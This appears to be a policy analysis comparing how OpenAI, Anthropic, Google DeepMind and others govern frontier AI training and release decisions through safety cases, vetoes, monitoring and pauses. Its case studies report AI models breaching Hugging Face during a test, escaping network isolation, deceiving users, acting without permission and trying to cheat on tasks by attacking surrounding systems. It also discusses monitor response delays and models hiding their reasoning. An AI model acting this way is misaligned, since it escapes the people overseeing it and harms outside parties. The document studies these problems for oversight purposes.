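The rules for Critical apply during development, so OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving Astra and for all other cyber-related work. Many training and testing jobs did not meet that standard, so the company paused them until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

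OpenAI also changed its monitoring because of the determination. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, OpenAI already applied its alert rules during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. After 7 August, it applied them whenever Astra used tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

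OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being identified. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after the concern is identified, even if staff meet both deadlines. Software can do serious damage in less time than that, as when faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Monitoring at this speed is a useful second defence, but a safety case could not rely on it alone to stop a fast attack.

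The release decision came next. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group would review the safeguards report, and the chief executive or his delegate would accept or reject the residual risk. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, Astra would presumably fall into the third cyber tier, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so OpenAI would have to justify the remaining risk in writing. Neither framework required a dissent report or gave the head of safety a veto. OpenAI proposed both a few weeks after Astra's release, but for a different kind of decision.

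### The September guidelines for training runs

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, presented guidelines for the company's own training runs and invited feedback. OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and said it was still writing a framework to codify them. It also doubted that safety cases for AI could yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting the measures into practice internally at the time.

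The procedure begins before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues, with a safety case that has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report, and the safety case then goes to the senior leaders who hold the individual vetoes described in the previous section.

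Requiring a second risk estimate is a good idea because it shows the people with vetoes where to look. If the training team puts the chance of an escape at one in 1,000 and the dissenter puts it at one in 20, the leaders can ask what explains the difference. The weakness is that "another team member" could be someone who sits next to the authors and has the same manager. Appointed dissent also has the problem Nemeth found in her experiments, though it matters less if the dissenter can produce a working escape from the sandbox.

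The vetoes have a similar weakness. If OpenAI still has the reporting lines it had in July, the head of safety works under a research vice-president, and a research vice-president can also sit on the panel. The head of safety may then have to veto a run that her own boss has approved. She has the formal power to do so, but most people would find it hard to use.

Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management. OpenAI's guidelines give the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to check whether its argument is valid. Both can therefore object, but neither can stop a run under this procedure.

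Several of the technical requirements protect evidence that a later reviewer would need. OpenAI wants developers to store transcripts of their agents' actions where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. According to The Indian Express, it also wants to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, the programs that score the model during training. If a grader punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Apollo Research is testing a set of claims, one of which is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and that claim depends on models not learning to hide their reasoning.

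Other requirements are meant to keep models from learning bad behaviour during training. Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and developers adjust the graders to penalise models that try. After a safety analysis, developers also test sandboxes by having partly trained versions of the frontier model try to break out of them.

If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to carry out a plan to pause every run that relies on the affected assumption. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training to see whether the behaviour stops, or by rerunning the model to see how often it repeats the behaviour. Employees can ask for the original transcripts and for samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI also wants developers to tell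 affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish the findings once the investigation ends.

Employee access may prove one of the more valuable provisions because it lets people outside the training team check the official explanation, although they get access only after something has gone wrong.

Mowshowitz thinks that implementing the whole list would put developers far ahead of where they are now. But he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries that it relies on enumerating risks. For example, OpenAI wants monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misaligned behaviour. A developer can measure that share by planting examples, but it can't plant examples of behaviour that nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. That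 seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against any claim that the model is trustworthy, even if it is also evidence that the safeguards work.

The guidelines' main limitation is that they cover only reinforcement learning. Starting there made sense because OpenAI's latest escape, on 20 September, had happened during training. But as written, the guidelines require a dissent and allow several vetoes for a model's training run, while the decision to offer that model to the public falls under an older procedure that has neither.

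### Stage reviews

OpenAI addressed the other stages on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At each review, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards together, so a model that is acceptable in a sandbox might be unacceptable on an employee's laptop.

During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment, so it trains frontier models in sandboxes and virtual machines on isolated computers, without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of these environments. In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, IT之家 reports.

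OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own switch or remember to connect one. A much longer delay can come before the instruction, because staff may take an hour to notice and assess an alert.

OpenAI counts safety cases among the new processes it has introduced, a firmer statement than it made in September. Under its April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group was responsible for reviewing the reports. Now determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting it each time. The new wording also leaves open who makes the determinations. OpenAI might have meant that routine approvals don't need the group, which would be reasonable, but then it should specify which approvals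 are routine.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and its central document is the risk report, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the report's contents as factual information, threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic also intends to report the total risk from its models, even where competitors' models are already as dangerous and its own add little to the risk.

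If several of a company's models share a weakness in their training or security, a single report covering all of them needs to describe it only once, while separate safety cases would each have to repeat it. But a company can't use a periodic report to approve each new model before release, because a model that comes out a week after one report could be in use for months before the next.

The previous version of the policy, from 2025, set out the order of steps for a single model more clearly. Staff wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed. On high-stakes questions, they would probably ask for internal and external feedback first. If they decided to proceed, they had to send the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer is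 the executive responsible for carrying out the policy and receiving reports that the company has broken it. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

As Mowshowitz reads version 3.0, the chief executive, the "CSO", the board and the trust could each veto big advances in capability. The CSO is presumably the chief science officer, the post Jared Kaplan held when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A veto would give the board and the trust more power than merely being informed, but how much more depends on what counts as a big advance and who decides that.

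Anthropic, for example, placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, the level for novel weapons. Its ASL-3 protections, the company's stronger standard of safeguards against misuse and theft, should therefore apply, as Mowshowitz says they should across Anthropic's models. A risk report should also cover Mythos 5.1. If a later model reached CB-2, that would probably count as a big advance and bring in the board. Judging whether a model is below CB-2 therefore helps determine how far up the company the decision has to go.

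Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. He regards it as a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and thinks its central principle is trust in the company. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements that it may revise, although it will try not to make them less ambitious. Anthropic distinguishes between what it will do on its own and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz finds this awkward because, if safety requires what Anthropic would ask of every developer, a company that does only what Anthropic will do on its own is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough.

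The distinction is defensible, since Anthropic may think that some measures are worthwhile only if competitors adopt them too. But the policy's readers then need to know what the company will do in the meantime, and Mowshowitz finds it ambiguous how far Anthropic would go alone.

The policy also commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. In practice it has gone further with METR, giving METR's staff "employee-like access" to its internal systems, though employees are not supposed to share details such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

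Researchers at Anthropic have written about safety cases, using the British government institute's definition. They said that a safety case should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and they called their texts sketches. The company's official procedure uses risk reports instead, but the August 2026 report has numbered claims, and a reviewer can treat much of it as a safety case.

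### Google DeepMind

Of these companies, Google has gone furthest in building safety cases into its framework. When a model reaches one of Google's critical capability levels, staff have to write a safety case showing that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before external launch. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research and development. Such a model could be dangerous before any customer used it, for example if it helped develop its successors faster than staff could check them.

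Whether a company-wide coding assistant would need a safety case depends on what counts as a large-scale internal deployment. Barrett's team found the term "internal deployment" ambiguous in DeepMind's earlier safety case, and the same ambiguity remains here.

For example, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from Gemini 4 Argon. On that finding, the rule for internal deployments would not apply, and Google could give the model to its own engineers without a safety case. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached thresholds for some other dangers. It would need a safety case before launch if it treated Argon as having reached a critical level, but not if Argon had reached only the new, lower level for stealth and situational awareness.

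Google has said less about the people involved. It named three internal councils that might approve a response plan in the February 2025 version of its framework: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It didn't say which council would handle a particular model, or who would argue against the safety case before the council met. A governance body can in effect block a launch by judging the safety case inadequate, but outsiders can't tell how many people share that power or whether they are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

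### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large American developers published frameworks in 2025 that assign fewer roles. At Microsoft, staff send the executives responsible for AI governance a recommendation on each model with high-risk capabilities. It has to argue that the company has reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. This is roughly a safety case with the benefits added, although Microsoft doesn't use the term. The executives or their delegates judge the argument, the risk and the benefits together when they make the decision, which is the arrangement warned against in the last section.

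At Amazon, the team that runs the evaluations reports any model over a critical threshold to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model. Senior leaders then have to approve the safeguards before release. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards after other staff have reviewed the assessment. Its framework calls for Meta to stop developing a model with critical risk, and to hold back a model with high risk, until it has reduced the risk.

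xAI relied more on numbers. It would accept a model that gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, and that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Limits like these are easy to check. But xAI would still need an argument to explain why a model that is dishonest 49% of the time on the test is safe to release, and a safety case is where it would have to make one.

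### Who does what

The table compares the procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Undisclosed" means that the company's published rules don't identify anyone for the role. Other sources identify some of OpenAI's authors. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of the launch reports, also helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. The outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November are meant to complement its safety cases, according to Mowshowitz, and neither framework gives them a say in a release.

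| | OpenAI: release | OpenAI: reinforcement learning run | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capabilities and safeguards reports | Safety case, under guidelines still in development | Risk report on all its models | Safety case |
| Author | Staff; names undisclosed | Training team, with a senior leader accountable | Staff; names undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Challenger | Safety Advisory Group | Another team member, in a dissent report | Internal challenger undisclosed; external review is an aim | Undisclosed |
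| Decider | Chief executive or his delegate | Senior leaders from research and safety, and the chief scientist | For big advances, the chief executive and others with a veto; otherwise undisclosed | An internal governance body; members undisclosed |
| Veto | None for the advisory group | Each senior leader on the panel | For big advances: chief executive, CSO, board and trust | The governance body, by finding the case inadequate |
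| Board role | Oversees, and can reverse a decision | Its safety committee can see the safety case | Possible veto on big advances | Undisclosed |
| Outside readers | Experts, if OpenAI chooses to ask | Auditors; outside assessors since November 2026 | METR; the public, for published reports | The public, for what Google publishes |
| Trigger | High before release; Critical during development too | Starting or continuing a run; a flaw that could invalidate the case | Every three to six months; a big advance | A critical level, before external launch; for AI research, also before large internal use |
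| Uses the term "safety case" | Yes, in the November 2026 post; not in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, as an aspiration | Yes, in research; the official document is a risk report | Yes, as a requirement |

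## How were actual release and training decisions made?

Frontier developers seldom publish records of their release and training decisions. Outsiders have to reconstruct them from company posts, executives' statements, leaks and, in one case, court testimony. These sources usually describe the evidence and the outcome, but rarely name the person who decided or anyone who objected.

### Claude Opus 4

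In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that ability in every earlier model. It couldn't clearly rule it out for Opus 4, but it hadn't established that the model had the ability either.

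Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a precaution. It added filters for a narrow range of weapons questions and tightened security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It reserved the right to relax these measures if more testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Under its policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

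Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 because the inability argument failed, and nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous. The decision did fairly little harm to Anthropic's business, since the company still released the model and most customers never ask the questions that the filters block. A company will find it easiest to accept the burden of proof when it can launch the model even if it fails to meet that burden.

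### OpenAI's largest training run

OpenAI faced a more expensive choice in August 2026, when it was planning its largest reinforcement learning run. One reason not to go ahead was that its models had breached Hugging Face during a test in July. Another was that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August, from internal evaluations and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

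The breach drew attention to an earlier decision that OpenAI had apparently not treated as a safety decision. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, without running its reasoning monitors on them. Whoever approved resuming them accepted a risk to other companies, and a decision gate for releases would not have applied to that choice.

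After the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept the largest run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment and check that the safeguards worked. The company acknowledged that the new security standards had already brought "great cost and delays".

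OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that the new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It did not report the results of the smaller runs, which were the evidence it had been waiting for. The post contains a good deal of evidence about Astra, but the held-back runs were for future versions, which might behave differently.

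It also doesn't name the person who approved the restart. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI hadn't said who had earlier decided to slow Astra down. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about the failures before the breach, though OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

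On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, a research model got past OpenAI's network isolation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI credits a monitor with detecting the incident. The incident is a reason to have several safeguards, since the monitor worked when the isolation failed, but it also suggests that OpenAI had been too confident in its containment when it restarted the run.

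### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

The release of Astra is the best-documented of these decisions. OpenAI first tested its hacking ability with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known security flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

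OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough, both against malicious users and against the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

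These are large improvements, but neither result would be enough alone. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10). The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the other layers, such as the classifiers that look for misuse and the stricter treatment of high-risk accounts. The second result, no attempts in 100 tests, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A capable model might also recognise a test modelled on such a well-known incident.

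OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and attached conditions to its release. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to its advanced cyber abilities, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Monitors would automatically stop activity that looked unauthorised, even though this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Limiting access meant giving up some sales, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

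*Path to Astra* doesn't say whether the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, or whether anyone argued against the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration about the earlier delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needs only after Astra had reached that level. The framework does not specify them, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI took less than four weeks to set the standard and judge that it had met it, with a launch waiting. The safeguards may still have been good, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI chose the standard because its evidence would meet it.

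### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was a better writer than its predecessors and better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also deceptive, tended to act without permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

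Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain gave the company's public explanation, but that doesn't establish whether she made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

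Testers found a problem, and someone with enough authority took it seriously. The public accounts don't attribute the cancellation to a safety case or to a Preparedness Framework threshold. OpenAI didn't publish its guidelines for training runs until the same day.

Mowshowitz notes that Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If that is right, the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution than it first seems. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A model that customers would love but that endangers everyone else would be a harder test. Astra came closer to that, and OpenAI released it with restrictions.

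### October to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. It began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A safety case for GPT-6.2 would have to explain what had changed since GPT-6.1. If the developers had trained away the deception, it would need evidence that the model had become more honest, not just better at passing the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

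Anthropic's most costly known decision of the period was to delay training its next model. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the model's pre-training from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move from developing new models to work such as alignment. Anthropic is also building computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though its current models remain available.

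Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. He wanted Anthropic to meet a higher standard of safety. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed a breach, an alarming test result or both. Anthropic's decision is harder to assess because outsiders have no failed test to examine. HuffPost Greece reports in *Anthropic* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A reviewer would want to know how much progress the company would consider sufficient.

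Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so Amodei was announcing a delay to new shareholders. The company's shares rose 8% on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, but it suggests that a short, well-explained delay need not alarm them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

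Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think these steps are too small. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal wouldn't make it safe.

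### When the rules depend on competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 clause on rivals' unsafe releases also allows the rules for these decisions to change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, took this to mean that OpenAI might even release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it part of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said it showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone".

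Other experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories and its attention to dangers such as models evading their safeguards. A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if it is already available elsewhere. But that argument supports relaxing only the safeguards against that particular danger, because another company's release does not make OpenAI's own model more trustworthy.

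OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in *Path to Astra*, claiming that its safeguards were sufficient. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has since said it paused training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI uses this to argue for common standards, so that the more careful companies don't fall behind.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would delay only while it had a significant lead over its competitors, and it could resume sooner if it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Amodei gave part of the reasoning in his November essay, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes. He called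 pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

The old promise may not have been credible, since a company has a strong reason to break such a promise if it expects a less careful rival to overtake it. But under the new one, the size of a company's lead limits how much safety work it will do. Suppose Anthropic had a lead of two months and its researchers found a problem that would take six months to fix. The policy would let it proceed after two months without fixing the problem. A company also has to guess how large its lead is, because its rivals don't disclose everything they have built, and executives who wanted to continue would have a reason to guess low.

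In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the same kind of danger differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some of its work a few days after Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own. Anthropic argued that the safeguards in a 186-page report, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the aim should be enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether companies take it by choice or because they have to.

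Short release cycles make that difficult. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 as planned, it would have replaced its flagship model after one or two months. Cancelling the launch lengthened the interval to about eleven weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the cycle has become too fast, and argues that companies can skip a release and learn from the failure. After the cancellation, he also suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Such an informal arrangement could ease the pressure on both companies, but he warned that an official commitment might raise legal problems.

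Developers can also avoid a review by deciding that a model doesn't need one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn note that other companies have published safety reports months late or not at all. A report published after release can still help outside researchers, but it can't affect the decision to release the model.

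### OpenAI's safety reorganisation

OpenAI changed who worked on these decisions while it was making them. In July 2026, it moved its safety teams under its research organization. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain now holds the post. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left around this time. So did Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group.

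The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

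Both accounts say that different senior people are now responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Obsolete describes how OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups in 2024: the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and the group that advised on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence.

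According to TNW, OpenAI described the July change as streamlining. The new arrangement could have advantages. A biologist who works beside the engineers will hear about a change to the model sooner than one in a separate department, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But, as with a safety case written by specialists, somebody has to look for dangers that fall between the specialists' areas, and OpenAI's description suggests that this is Jain's job.

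OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 two months after the reorganisation, and researchers' concerns were central to the decision. This is some evidence that safety staff kept their influence, but it doesn't show that they would prevail over a more valuable launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a lawsuit filed in November in which California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the broadest version of these allegations.

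The departures are harder to interpret. Agarwal and Heidecke had experience that OpenAI can't quickly replace, but people leave companies for many reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. If he is right, staff can influence decisions without a formal veto, because the company needs them to build the next model.

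### Did a written safety case change any decision?

The table sets out what prompted each decision and what part a written rule or argument is known to have played.

| Decision | What prompted it | Known part of a written rule or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Tests that could no longer rule out a dangerous ability | The policy required the safeguards unless Anthropic could rule the ability out |
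| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber results | The Preparedness Framework required tighter controls on Astra; OpenAI added the hold on the run |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | Astra's cyber results | The framework required sufficient safeguards but did not define them for this level |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests and researchers' concerns | None |
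| OpenAI's pause in September | A model getting past its network isolation | None |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | The company's wish for more time to improve security and alignment | None |

There is no public evidence that a safety case changed any of these decisions. Test results and incidents influenced them most. Written rules mattered in the first three because they set out in advance how to respond to a worrying result. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Without that threshold, its executives might have spent the day debating whether the result was worrying.

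The clearest use of a long written argument was to justify continuing. In August, Anthropic cited its 186-page report to explain why it didn't need to pause. This was legitimate, since a good safety case should sometimes justify going ahead. But if a company cites a document only when it supports continuing, outsiders can't tell whether the company relied on it or had already decided.

Most of these decisions also came before OpenAI introduced safety cases, so they can't show whether its new process works. The Insider reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If reviewers reject some of those jobs, safety cases will have begun to change outcomes, though outsiders may never hear about the rejections.

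### The refusals that nobody hears about

A company has to announce a model it releases, but it can usually keep quiet about one it decides not to release. Suppose a developer considers 25 models, rejects five and discloses one of the rejections. Outsiders see 20 releases and one rejection, and may conclude that the company rejects about 5% of its models when it actually rejects 20%.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models on two occasions, and that its questions or requests for data had led to delays on many others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than anything in the framework, but it became public because of a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain says it is still unclear which models the committee delayed or why, and calls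 on OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on its mission.

Safety cases may have changed decisions without the public hearing about it. If written safety cases had changed ten decisions across the industry, and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) of hearing about none of them. The lack of public examples is therefore some evidence that safety cases have had no effect, but not very strong evidence. As in other industries, their most useful effects may be even less visible, because when engineers fix a weakness early, there is no refusal to report.

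The refusals that become public aren't a random sample either. A company has more reason to announce one if customers were expecting the model, journalists already have the story or the announcement would make the company look responsible. It has less reason to disclose that its reviewers rejected a model three times before approving it. Developers could correct much of this bias by publishing each year how many proposed training runs and deployments their reviewers considered, delayed, restricted and refused. They could do this without describing the dangerous details of any model.

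## What can reviewers from outside the company add?

Readers have to take most of a safety case on trust, because the company ran the tests, chose which results to include and knows what it left out. If developers published how many models they had refused to release, for example, readers would still have to trust the company's own count. Outside reviewers can reduce how much everyone else has to take on trust, but the size of the reduction depends on the job they are doing.

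| Job | Question | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | How does the model behave in this test? | Whether the test matters to the argument |
| Checking one claim | Is this claim true? | Whether the other claims hold and the conclusion follows |
| Reviewing the whole case | Does the evidence justify the conclusion? | Whether the company disclosed everything relevant |
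| Auditing the procedure | Did the company do what its own rules require? | Whether the rules are good enough |

Governments have mostly supplied evidence. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June. The American agreements also covered joint work on testing and reducing risks, but the company still decided whether a bad result changed a release. Government testing before release is therefore not evidence that the government influenced the decision.

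Competitors can supply evidence too. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported. Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially related to misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models did less well on jailbreak tests than on some other tests. A rival has rare expertise and little reason to be lenient. But these models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release.

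This kind of work is not an audit. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot. METR was bound by confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to inform a deployment decision.

### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

METR has since reviewed whole arguments. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic wrote as practice for obligations it might later take on. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One commentator, in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case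 for a model, although DeepMind had published its scheming case five months earlier.

Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

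According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR a draft of the report on 20 August, and METR published its review about ten weeks later, on 28 October. METR saw the unredacted report, a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

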